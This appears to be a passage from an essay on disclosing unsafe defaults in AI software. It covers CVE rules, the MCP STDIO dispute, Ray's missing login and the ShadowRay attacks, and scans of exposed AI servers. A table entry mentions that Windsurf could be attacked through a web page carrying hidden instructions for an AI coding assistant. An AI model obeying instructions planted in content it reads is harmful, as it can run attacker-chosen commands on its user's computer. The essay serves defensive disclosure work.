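PyTorch had a safe loading mode that downstream developers could have switched on, so projects that called torch.load without it each get their own CVE ID. This is what happened with Lightning and the other three libraries. Still, a CNA could reasonably question whether the mode counts as a secure option when it rejects some models that people use.

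Copied code also makes it hard to decide how many CVE IDs to assign. SGLang's developers adapted a file from vLLM, so under a strict reading of the rules, the flaw in that file would get one ID covering both projects. But developers soon edit what they copy, and a CNA that can't tell whether two projects still share the vulnerable code should assign two IDs.

A single number makes the upstream project look responsible, while separate numbers make it look as if each downstream developer made a mistake. The count also affects what operators can find out. The rule on misused functions covers only "known" vulnerable implementations, so a project that nobody has examined gets no number.

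### Who decides, and how to object

The CNA whose scope best fits the product has the first chance to assign a CVE number. That CNA is often the supplier, which is then the first to judge whether there should be a record that might embarrass it.

If the supplier refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public. If it is public and the CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees CNAs) must make its own decision. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is private, a reporter whose CNA sees no vulnerability must use the dispute process, for which the rules set no comparable deadline. A reporter who respects an embargo may therefore wait longer for an independent decision than one who publishes. The programme does not require any particular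 disclosure policy, so this effect may be accidental.

Anyone may dispute a CNA's decision about whether something is a vulnerability, the assignment of a number, or the content of a record. The parties should try to settle the dispute themselves before starting the formal procedure. A CNA can then withdraw the record with an explanation, or keep it and mark it "disputed", as happened with a flaw in Ray, a tool for running AI workloads on many machines. CVE Program members who display a disputed record must show the tag and the explanation.

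### The maintainers' case

A loading function that would be dangerous in a public web service is harmless on the laptop of a researcher who opens only her own files. Usually only the person running the library, not its maintainers, knows which situation applies. Many maintainers therefore publish a threat model, which describes the attackers and inputs their software is and isn't meant to withstand.

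In machine learning, the argument that an unsafe default is not a vulnerability often starts from the claim that a model is a program. Apache Spark is a data-processing system, and its *Spark ML Model Security* tells users that loading a model is "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code". TensorFlow's developers also treat their library's models as programs, and they recognise memory errors as security issues only if an attacker can exploit them through harmless, production-grade models. On this view, a report that a malicious model can run code is true in the same way as a report that a malicious app can. The remedy in both cases is to avoid installing things from people you don't trust, or to run them in isolation.

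A threat model also saves maintainers time. Apache Commons, a collection of general-purpose Java libraries, has one for its Secure XML component, and its maintainers cite it when they close out-of-scope reports. They keep a version of the threat model for each release and judge each report by the version for the affected release. This prevents them from dismissing an embarrassing report by changing the threat model after they receive it.

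Maintainers who accept that a flaw is real may still have good reasons to leave it alone. Encryption and checks on data take computing time, which matters in a library that people choose for its speed. Somebody also has to write, test and support each fix, and any fix can break existing users' code. If a project has only a handful of developers, protecting a few operators from a danger that network settings could remove leaves less time for bugs that affect everyone.

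### XGBoost turns down five reports

XGBoost is a popular machine-learning library that banks use, for example, to detect fraud. Srivastava, in *I Found 5 Security Vulnerabilities in XGBoost. Here's What Happened*, described five flaws in version 3.2.0. Three were in how the library reads model files: it did not check that the positions stored in a file were valid, it mishandled malformed data, and it could free the same memory twice when loading several parts of a model at once. The other two affected training on several machines, where the workers exchanged pickled data and the program that coordinated them had no real authentication.

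XGBoost's maintainers fixed none of the issues Srivastava reported. He says they called his reports "suggestions" and that their reasons for not fixing the issues included "Performance implications" and "Lack of developer resources". They then published a page about the library's security limits, which he says XGBoost had not documented before.

XGBoost's *Security disclosure* says that the library is "not designed to protect against pickle data from an untrusted source" and that it lacks authentication and encryption between machines "for performance reasons". The disclosure advises operators to use a secured network. It also mentions reports the maintainers received about manipulated model files, and recommends testing a doubtful model in an isolated environment first.

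Srivastava's account differs from the maintainers' in places. He describes an attacker who joins a training cluster and uses XGBoost's broadcast function to run code on every other machine. The maintainers say that training itself does not use that function, which exists to help users write custom performance metrics. This makes the danger narrower than he suggests, though the maintainers add that other interfaces, such as the one for Spark, may also send pickled objects. The maintainers seem too relaxed about model files. They write that a manipulated file will make XGBoost crash, but when Srivastava tried 200 positions just beyond the valid range, the library read neighbouring memory each time without crashing. He does not describe how an attacker could obtain that data, but silent reads of the wrong memory may be harder to notice than a crash.

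Performance justifies some of these choices better than others. Encrypting every message between machines adds overhead throughout training, whereas a library can check a model file once, when loading it. The maintainers acknowledge that they could do more of this checking, but they object that validating everything in a file is "impractical", which sounds more like a shortage of staff than a need for speed. A staff shortage may justify leaving a flaw unfixed, but it doesn't affect whether the flaw is a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists.

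Srivastava was disappointed but thought the page useful, because operators could now find out what the library did not protect them from. He also warned of a "doc-shield": once a project has documented a behaviour as unsafe by design, its maintainers will reject later reports about it. The CVE rules limit this defence somewhat, because a page that maintainers publish in response to a report does not show that the behaviour was "consistently" documented, let alone widely known, when the reporter found it. But after a few years the same page may well satisfy a CNA, even if the code has not changed.

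### The MCP STDIO case

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI models use external tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported. Programmers usually build on MCP with one of its official software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for different programming languages.

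In MCP, a "client" inside an AI application connects to a "server" that offers some tool. With one connection method, called STDIO, the client starts the server as a program on its own computer, and the SDK runs whatever command it receives to do this. That is harmless if the application's developer or owner chose the command. But if the application takes the command from a stranger, the stranger can run almost anything on that computer, even if it isn't an MCP server.

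*Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026 by OX Security, which sells software-security tools, called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability". The company's researchers had made more than 30 separate disclosures to affected projects and had run commands on six live commercial platforms. They had also listed a harmless test server, standing in for a malicious one, in nine of 11 MCP directories.

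The headline figures are the company's own estimates, and it has a product to sell. Download counts say nothing about whether an application lets strangers choose commands. OX Security counted over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, but its announcement does not explain how it arrived at "up to 200,000" vulnerable ones. The flaws it found in individual products are much better evidence. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 with CVE numbers:

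| How an outsider could supply the command | Products |
|---|---|
| Through the application, without logging in | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) |
| Through the application, after logging in | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224) |
| By misusing a command on the application's approved list | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
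| Through a web page containing hidden instructions for an AI coding assistant | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| Through an option that the settings screen no longer showed | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) |

The developers of LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT issued patches, while Upsonic's developers added a warning. OX Security also found five earlier CVE records in which other researchers had reported the same kind of flaw in individual products. One was for MCP Inspector, a testing tool from the MCP project itself, so even people who knew the protocol well could make this mistake.

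Anthropic declined to change the protocol, told OX Security that the behaviour was "expected", and did not object to publication. Several of the replies appear in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own competing tool. The post dates OX Security's first contact with Anthropic to 7 January 2026 and quotes Anthropic's reply that "this design does represent a secure default". The developers of LangChain's MCP software replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. FastMCP's developers, who maintain another library for building MCP software, did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability because the specification calls for it.

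OX Security names 13 projects whose maintainers rejected its reports, including software from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. It sorts their reasons into three groups: the product exists to let users run code, the code only carries messages and its users must secure their own applications, or the commands run in an isolated environment. OX Security concedes that isolation protects other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the computing power for free. Most coding assistants ask the user to approve a change to the MCP settings, and their makers consider that approval sufficient even if the user does not understand what the change will do. Windsurf did not ask for approval, and it was the only coding assistant in OX Security's own findings to receive a CVE number.

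OX Security proposed that MCP's SDKs start only servers described in a fixed manifest, refuse commands not on an approved list, or require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using changeable commands. It also proposed that directories verify who published each server. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all of these proposals. The approved list is the least convincing, because OX Security's researchers had themselves bypassed such lists in Upsonic and Flowise. A list in the SDK could easily have the same weakness, though flyingpenguin treats the Flowise bypass as proof that developers cannot solve the problem in their own applications. An explicit dangerous mode looks more promising. Determined developers could still switch it on, but they would know they were enabling something dangerous.

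Anthropic did change the documentation. According to flyingpenguin, it added advice after OX Security's first report that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution". The Model Context Protocol's current *Security Policy* warns that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not isolate the program it starts. It also explains that the SDK does not protect a client and server from each other, since a malicious server can already run code once someone has started it. This boundary is sensible, but it does not quite cover OX Security's complaint, which is about an outsider choosing what a non-malicious client starts.

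Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* comes closer. It warns of malicious startup commands and requires any client with one-click installation to show the user the full command and ask for approval. The guide also describes STDIO as "not inherently vulnerable" and recommends it for servers on the user's own computer, because only the client that started a server can then access it. A separate Model Context Protocol proposal lists "silent command execution" among the dangers of one-click installation, so the project's developers evidently do not think every client handles commands safely.

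The largest revision of MCP since its launch came out on 28 July 2026. Its main features concern scaling, authorisation and user interfaces, and none of them limits the commands that STDIO will run. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they connect. If Kale is right, MCP is moving further from what OX Security wanted.

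### Applying the CVE rules to MCP

The August 2026 rules do not apply to earlier CVE assignments, but they are useful for testing the two sides' arguments. It isn't clear that rule 4.1.3 covers MCP. Someone always specifies a command when using STDIO, so there is arguably no default setting to judge. OX Security would answer that the unsafe default is the lack of any restriction on that command.

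Suppose a CNA accepts that answer. Anthropic can argue that nobody should be surprised when a function that asks for a command runs it, and that the specification describes this openly. OX Security can reply that developers in at least 17 projects failed to foresee the consequences, which is decent evidence of surprise. Anthropic has the better argument on direct exploitation, because an attacker cannot reach the SDK until someone builds an application that passes untrusted input to it. The flaws in several of those applications, however, were directly exploitable. The exception for documented defaults helps Anthropic less, because the project strengthened its warnings only after the report.

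Anthropic also could not settle the matter by calling the behaviour expected, because the rules give special weight to a supplier's view only when the supplier admits a vulnerability. Anthropic had already donated the protocol when OX Security made contact, and the MCP project now gets its CVE numbers through GitHub, which is a CNA.

The counting rules support Anthropic's position more clearly. If MCP offers a secure way to use STDIO, each known vulnerable application gets its own number and the protocol gets none. OX Security itself advises developers to keep outsiders' input away from STDIO commands or let it select only from trusted, pre-configured ones. That amounts to a secure way to use STDIO, so the separate numbers for LiteLLM, Windsurf and the other applications follow from the rules.

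OX Security still has a good engineering argument. When so many teams make the same mistake with the same function, changing the function is likely to prevent more harm than correcting the teams one by one, whether or not the issue is on the CVE list. The CVE rules leave some room for this view, since they require the CVE Program to consider updating the rules if a consensus forms that a "vulnerability-like" issue deserves recognition.

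In the meantime, separate CVE numbers help only users of products that researchers have examined. CNAs should not assign numbers to software that was never publicly available, so a company that made the same mistake in an in-house MCP application will never find a CVE record for it.

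## What does it mean that no deployed system is known to be at risk?

Because the finder of an unsafe default often cannot name an exposed system, the advisory might say that no deployed system is known to be at risk. Readers could easily take this as reassurance, but it can mean any of four things:

1. No exposed system exists.
2. Nobody has looked for one.
3. Some exposed systems probably exist, but nobody can identify their owners.
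4. People know of exposed systems, but nobody has seen an attack on one.

A system is exposed if an attacker's input can reach the unsafe code. For a server, this usually means that strangers can connect to it. For a library such as Lightning, it means that somebody uses the library to open files from strangers, which outsiders cannot observe.

The claim that no exposed system exists is by far the hardest to support, because much AI software runs on private networks. It is believable if the maintainers never released the unsafe code, but rarely otherwise. To say that nobody has looked for exposed systems, the reporter only has to be honest about what they and others have tried. To say that the owners of exposed systems can't be identified, the reporter needs evidence that people use the library in the dangerous way, and must have tried seriously to trace them. Saying that no attack has been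 seen means little unless somebody was in a position to see one.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Many people or machines fetch the library | Who uses it, and whether strangers' input reaches it |
| Code search | Public projects contain the unsafe call or setting | Private code, and whether anyone runs the public code |
| Internet scans | Servers answer strangers | Systems behind firewalls, and software that only opens files |
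| Attack reports | Attackers exploited at least one system | Attacks that victims never noticed or never disclosed |

All four kinds of evidence can reveal a danger, but none can rule one out.

### Ray: a missing login and a disputed CVE

Ray runs Python programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. AI developers use it to train and run models too large for one machine. Users can send work to a cluster through the Jobs API, an interface in Ray's web dashboard. By default, Ray did not check who was connecting, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could run code on the cluster.

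The security company Bishop Fox reported Ray's missing login and two other flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, on 28 August 2023. Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, reported the missing login to a bug-bounty platform at about the same time, but the platform closed his reports because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional. In November, Bishop Fox (2023) published an advisory. To indicate Ray's reach, it cited over 4,900 forks of the code and about five million downloads of a ready-to-run version, though neither figure identifies an exposed cluster.

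Ray's missing login was assigned CVE-2023-48022. On 30 November 2023, Anyscale wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* that this was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the security boundary, and operators have to keep untrusted machines out. It had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it and neglect to secure their networks. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a later release.

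That release took about two years. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, which still marks the flaw as disputed, operators can enable token authentication from version 2.52.0.

### ShadowRay

On 26 March 2024, Oligo Security announced that attackers were exploiting the missing login, and named the attacks ShadowRay. They were the first known campaign against AI workloads, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. The attackers mostly used the clusters' expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency. They could also reach database passwords, private keys, and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack.

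The earliest sign of an attack that Oligo's researchers found is a remote-control connection opened from a Ray cluster on 5 September 2023. That was eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and twelve weeks before the CVE record. Nothing suggests that the report leaked. Ray's documentation already told operators to keep clusters away from untrusted networks, so an attacker could have worked out the weakness without the report.

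It is less clear how many systems were affected. Oligo Security wrote of "thousands" of compromised servers and "hundreds" of compromised clusters. Both may be right, since a cluster contains many machines. When TechTarget asked about the scale of the attacks, Oligo's researchers said only that there were "many vulnerable machines". *March 28, 2024* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards. Censys could not tell which versions they ran, but this hardly mattered because no release had fixed the flaw. Its count is the better guide to how many dashboards were exposed, because it has a date and a definite unit.

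Operators had several reasons to miss the danger. Ray's own guide for deploying on Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of machines, encouraged them to make the dashboard accept connections from any network, and ready-made setups on GitHub did the same. Many security scanners did not report the flaw because its CVE record was marked "disputed", and Google's OSV database did not list it at the time. OSV's later entry, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), shows that GitHub did not review the advisory until 30 September 2025.

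By then, another group was probably already at work. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread their mining software across each cluster, then used hijacked clusters to attack others. GitLab removed the account that distributed the software on 5 November, but the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. The GitHub copy was taken down a week later, and they replaced it the same day.

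Using the search engine Shodan, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. They acknowledge that some were honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers) and that they had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised. They say there were "a few thousand" in 2024, but a caption calls the growth tenfold, which would imply about 20,000. The campaign is well documented, but 230,000 is not a count of victims, or even of clusters that an attacker could take over.

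### What could Bishop Fox have known in August 2023?

Bishop Fox knew that the default was unsafe and that Ray was popular. It could also have read the deployment guides and searched public code for setups that opened the dashboard to every network. Nobody seems to have published a count of exposed dashboards from that summer, but a search engine for internet-connected devices would probably have found some, since Censys found 315 seven months later.

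If Bishop Fox had written on 28 August that it knew of no system under attack, the statement would have been true, but an attack would have made it out of date within about a week. Bishop Fox could not easily have discovered that attack afterwards, because Oligo's evidence came largely from the compromised clusters, including the lists of past jobs on their dashboards.

A later Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, also went from no known exploitation to confirmed attacks. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), it lets a malicious website or advertisement attack Ray through a developer's browser. On 28 November 2025, CISA recorded a proof of concept but no exploitation. On 17 August 2026, it confirmed attacks and gave US federal agencies three days to patch or stop using the software, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported. The flaw can also affect a laptop that accepts no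 connections from the internet, so even a perfect internet scan would have missed some of the machines at risk.

### How researchers count exposed AI servers

Search engines such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA continually contact addresses across the internet and store the replies. Researchers search these replies for signs of a particular program, such as its usual port number (the numbered channel on which it listens) or the title of its web page. They may then contact the servers directly to check.

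In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA to look for 15 tools that people use to build or run AI systems. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. They then sent requests, without logging in, to a random sample of servers for most of the tools. About 80% of the Ollama servers answered, compared with 14% for Jupyter Notebook, 3% for vLLM and 0.5% for Open WebUI.

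These differences are more informative than the total. Ollama has no login by default, and if the sample is representative, about 125,000 of its servers would have answered requests from anyone. The total counts services rather than separate machines. For example, 6,206 of the services shared one domain name and only two internet addresses.

Counts of Ollama servers exposed to the internet vary more than a hundredfold. Cisco found just over 1,100 through Shodan in September 2025. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated the search in April 2026 and found over 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported 12,269 in February 2026. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that a scan by the security company SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000.

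Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted and for how long. Shodan listed nearly 20,000 Ollama servers in 2026, while another academic team found 152,137 over 362 days. The longer count includes servers that had since disappeared, and it may include the same machine more than once if its address changed. Servers can disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers, found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers were gone by the next scan, about 72 hours later.

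What a team finds also depends on where it looks. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports only one exposed Ollama server, but the researchers were scanning routers and similar devices, which rarely run language models. They warn against concluding that exposure is negligible elsewhere.

### Why an exposed server may not be exploitable

A server may respond to a stranger's first message but require a password before doing anything useful. It may run a corrected version, or have the vulnerable feature switched off, as most vLLM servers did with the old engine V0. It may also hold nothing of value. Cisco's researchers found that only about 20% of the Ollama servers they counted were actively hosting models that a stranger could use.

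In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Shodan and FOFA to find 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one MCP's opening message, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers. Of the 7,973 servers that replied, 3,233 (about 41%) offered their tools without any login.

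The team then examined a random selection of the servers without a login. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one, which its owner had meant to be internal, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The 41% figure therefore greatly overstates how common serious leaks are, though not every server was a harmless demonstration. The study covers only servers reached over a network, so it cannot measure the STDIO problem, which arises when an application starts a program on its own computer.

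Honeypots, or decoy servers, let researchers observe attackers without touching anyone else's system. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days from 29 June 2026. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the software or its models, and some came from legitimate scanners. Other visitors tried to read cloud passwords, install cryptocurrency miners or replace models with altered ones under the same names. An operator who leaves Ollama open can expect such attempts, although a honeypot cannot show how often they succeed against real servers. Honeypots also inflate scan counts of exposed servers, because a good imitation of Ollama looks like a real one.

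### How far may a researcher go?

The surest way to find out whether a server is exploitable is to exploit it. For Ray, that means submitting a job, which runs the researcher's code on someone else's machines. Most researchers stop well short of this, though at different points.

Searching an existing index involves no new contact with the server, although the search engine has already contacted it. To examine whether these engines follow ethical guidelines, *Revealing the black box of device search engine* (2025) traced 1,407 of the addresses they scan from. For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys asked servers to list their tools but never ran any of them. Researchers at Intruder, another security company, sent the prompt "Hello" to strangers' Ollama servers. The prompt is harmless, but answering it uses a little of the owner's computing power without permission.

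Hou and colleagues went further and tested the addresses through which Ollama creates, copies and deletes models. A deletion request could destroy somebody's work if it names a real model, though it does no damage if the model doesn't exist. Zhou and colleagues found that a stranger could query the customer database, and then reported the problem to the owner. They had to look at what the server offered to know that the problem was urgent, but the customers whose details were in the database had not agreed to let researchers look.

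The law is unclear about when researchers may access other people's computers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization". The offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends on whether people know that the access they seek is unauthorised. Neither offence requires damage. In 2022 a US appeals court, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, found that the American ban probably does not cover web pages that anyone can open without a password. But LinkedIn's members had chosen to make those pages public, so researchers cannot safely assume that the ruling protects them if they access a server whose owner left it without a password by mistake.

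In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent a server's owner from suing, and it does not apply in other countries. A reporter can reduce the legal risk by using existing indexes of internet-connected servers, sending only requests that change nothing, and stopping as soon as private data appears.

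Operators can test their own systems without any of these problems. The day after Oligo's announcement, Anyscale released a tool that lists the ports a Ray cluster uses and has an outside server try to connect to them. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) acknowledges that an open port may belong to another program or require a login, and that an unusual network setup can hide an open port. Anyscale also said it might collect the results to learn how common the problem was. Collecting results this way requires no intrusion, though it would leave out everyone who never ran the tool. Anyscale could have offered the tool when it first received the report, seven months earlier.

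### "No known victim, so no duty to notify"

A reporter who knows of no victim might conclude that they have no duty to notify anyone before publishing. This argument has some force, because private notice is supposed to protect the people a flaw endangers by giving them time to act and a say in the timing. With an unsafe default, the reporter does not know who these people are and cannot consult them. Only a public warning can reach them, and until then they do not know about a danger they might remove in minutes by closing a port. The maintainer is not in danger and may deny that there is anything to fix.

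In the Ray case, Bishop Fox gave Anyscale about 90 days' private notice, and Anyscale left the default as it was. At least one attacker was apparently active during that time. Operators could have protected themselves without a patch by blocking outside access to the dashboard, if they had known to do so, and the delay seems not to have helped them.

Even when no deployed system is known to be at risk, there is reason to tell the maintainers. They are not victims, but they can change the software for everyone, including operators the reporter will never identify. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, said it had merged fixes for two of the five reported flaws before their CVE records became public. Even for a flaw it disputed, Anyscale could correct the deployment guides and build a checking tool, which an outside reporter like Bishop Fox could not do on Ray's behalf.

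The fact that a reporter knows of no system at risk also doesn't mean that nobody could find one. Censys located exposed dashboards with an ordinary scan, and Oligo's researchers identified and reported a number of clusters, most of which attackers had already hacked. Zhou and colleagues traced the owner of the customer database. But more than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name, which leaves a reporter with little more than an internet address and perhaps the name of a hosting company. Still, a reporter who hasn't tried to find the owners cannot fairly say that there is nobody to notify.

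The public warning also failed to reach everyone who needed it. Bishop Fox's advisory, the CVE record and Anyscale's reply were all public by the end of November 2023, yet attackers were still taking over clusters two years later. Publication also helped attackers to some extent. That same month, Protect AI, the company behind the bug-bounty platform, released a working module for Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, with its own disclosure. The first cryptocurrency miner that Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024, though there is no evidence that the module led to it.

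The case against waiting for a known victim is therefore much stronger than the case for skipping private notice. How long that notice should last is a separate question, and the Ray case suggests that a maintainer's refusal to act is a good reason to shorten it.

A public warning also works only if operators realise it applies to them. When CISA confirmed attacks on the later Ray flaw, Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) pointed out that Ray can be hard to find because teams often install it as a Python package inside a larger AI system. Some of the operators who most needed to act may not have known they were running Ray.

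## Who should be told, and in what order?

A reporter who can't find a library's operators can nearly always find its code, and often the people who wrote it. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, addresses flaws that involve several software makers in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). FIRST considers coordination unnecessary if a flaw has no affected users, as with experimental, internal or unpublished products, so a released library whose users are merely unknown does not qualify. Even when no users are affected, FIRST makes exceptions for flaws that may exist in similar products, new kinds of weakness, and disagreements between maker and reporter. Most class-level flaws would fall under at least one of these exceptions.

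One of FIRST's examples shows what can happen when reporters publish a vulnerability without telling the people who can fix it. In January 2015, a paper at the AppSec California conference described how attackers could sometimes run code through Apache Commons Collections, a shared Java library. The researchers did not inform the Apache project. That November, a blog post published exploits for several products based on the paper, again without directly warning the products' makers. For ten months, anyone who had read the paper could have looked for vulnerable products, while the people able to fix them may not have known about the problem.

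### How to reach an open-source project

Many projects have a security policy that explains how to report a flaw, usually in a file called SECURITY.md in the code repository or security.txt on the website. According to the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, a policy typically includes a contact and an expected response time. It may also include a promise not to take legal action over good-faith reports.

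The policy may point to a dedicated email address. GitHub also has a private reporting form, but maintainers have to switch it on. Only they and the reporter can see the report, and they can prepare the fix and the advisory in the same place.

Other projects use bug bounty platforms, which pay for valid findings. Huntr, Protect AI's platform, specialises in open-source AI software. A platform is a poor route for reporting a disputed default if it accepts the maintainers' view of what counts as a flaw. Bryce Bearchell had this problem when he reported Ray's missing login. Reporters should also read the terms, because some programmes forbid them to tell anyone else without permission. OpenSSF considers such terms exceptionally rare for open-source bounties, but they would seriously hinder a reporter who needs to warn other projects with the same flaw.

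If a project has no private channel, OpenSSF suggests using the public issue tracker to ask for a security contact, without describing the flaw. The reporter can also try the most active contributors, a foundation that hosts the project, or a company that builds on it, or tell the oss-security mailing list that they have a private issue to report. Patience helps, because most open-source projects have only one or two developers, who are often unpaid.

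### What to put in a report about a default

OpenSSF recommends describing the flaw, its cause and its likely impact in enough detail for the maintainers to reproduce it. Reporters should add any deadline they have in mind and say who else knows about the flaw. They should send a proof of concept only after setting up a secure channel. OpenSSF also suggests writing the report so that it can later serve as the public advisory.

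With an unsafe default, the maintainers also need to know what a safer one would cost their users. For Lightning's old loading call, a useful report could have covered these points:

| Part of the report | Content in the Lightning case |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Lightning releases that leave the safe mode off, and how the PyTorch version changes the result |
| Conditions | A user makes the plain loading call on a checkpoint from someone they have no reason to trust |
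| Proposed default | Safe mode on, with an explicit option to turn it off |
| What the change would break | Checkpoints that contain objects the safe mode rejects, including some that people need to resume training |
| Protection in the meantime | Turning on the safe mode by hand, and opening doubtful files in isolation |
| Other projects | Those known to call torch.load in the same way, and which of them the reporter has contacted |

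Reporters are most likely to neglect what the new default would break, although this may decide whether the maintainers agree to the change. They can estimate the breakage by trying the new default on popular public models, much as Kellas and colleagues did for PyTorch's safe mode. The maintainers can then weigh the breakage against the danger, and the reporter may find that a different default would break less.

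### Who comes first for each kind of flaw

In CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure), the order depends on who has to write the fix. In a "vertical" supply chain, one developer fixes a component and everyone downstream adopts the new version. In a "horizontal" one, many developers have the same flaw and each has to write a fix. For the five routes to a class-level flaw, this suggests the following order:

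| How the flaw spread | Tell first | Tell next | Use a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe default in one library | The library's maintainers | Downstream projects that override the default or need changes of their own | If the maintainers refuse or don't answer |
| Risky function in a shared dependency | Projects that pass untrusted data to it, and the function's maintainers | Other projects that use the function | If there are too many projects to contact |
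| Copied code | The original project and all known copies, together | Active forks, and websites that publish the code as an example | If there are many copies, or their maintainers can't agree on a date |
| Same pattern written independently | The most widely used vulnerable projects, together | Other active projects | In most cases |
| Protocol design | The protocol's maintainers and the main implementers | Everyone else who implements it | From the start |

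Telling the upstream maintainers is enough if a new default would protect everyone who upgrades. To find out, the reporter can check whether the main downstream projects would still be unsafe with the corrected library. Flair would still be unsafe because its maintainers turn off PyTorch's safe mode, so they need a separate report.

Sometimes a reporter finds a library's flaw in a downstream product and tells only that product's developers. FIRST warns that other users of the library may then never hear about it. It suggests that whoever receives the report pass it to the library's maintainers or a coordinator.

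When a library function is risky to use, the upstream maintainers may have little to fix. Pyzmq's maintainer could improve the documentation, but only the developers of each inference server could stop it from unpickling messages from untrusted senders. Telling only pyzmq's maintainer would have left those servers vulnerable.

Someone who finds a flaw in copied code should notify all the affected projects at the same time, because a fix in one copy can reveal the flaw in the others. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) describes how outsiders can study the first vendor's fix and work out that a second vendor has the same flaw. The danger is greater in open source, where anyone can usually read a fix as soon as the maintainers merge it. For example, anyone who read Meta's public fix to Llama Stack in October 2024 could learn what to look for in other inference servers.

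Getting several projects to publish together can be hard. According to CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization*, one vendor's customers shouldn't have to wait for a slower vendor, but the slower vendor's customers shouldn't face extra risk because another vendor was quick. CERT/CC sees no single right answer. If one project insists on moving quickly, the others can shorten the embargo to suit it, or the coordinator can notify that project later so that everyone finishes at about the same time. The coordinator can also wait until publication to notify it, but CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls this nearly always the worst choice.

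When programmers have made the same mistake independently, someone has to look for the other cases. FIRST's example is httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass information to programs. People discovered it in 2001 and rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated it widely across implementations until an exploit appeared in 2016. That investigation led to 14 CVE numbers. CERT/CC searched on a much larger scale and found faulty checks of encrypted connections in more than 23,000 Android apps. It coordinated with thousands of vendors, so mass notification is possible, at least for an organisation that specialises in it.

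Protocol flaws can be the hardest to handle, because all software that follows the specification may need to change. CERT/CC still counts a 2002 case involving SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex it has handled. Public discussion may not be enough to get such a flaw fixed. One program had a defence by 1999 against the Domain Name System weakness that Kaminsky later made famous, and people stressed the importance of that defence on public mailing lists. According to FIRST, many other programs still lacked it in 2008, when a practical exploit led to wide adoption.

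### What a coordinator can and cannot do

CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* recommends outside help when many vendors are involved, when the reporter lacks time or experience, or when reporter and vendor disagree. Disagreement is common with unsafe defaults, because the parties may agree on all the technical facts but not on whether there is a vulnerability. A coordinator can analyse the problem independently. If the maintainers' own CNA declines to assign a CVE number, CERT/CC can assign one for a case it coordinates.

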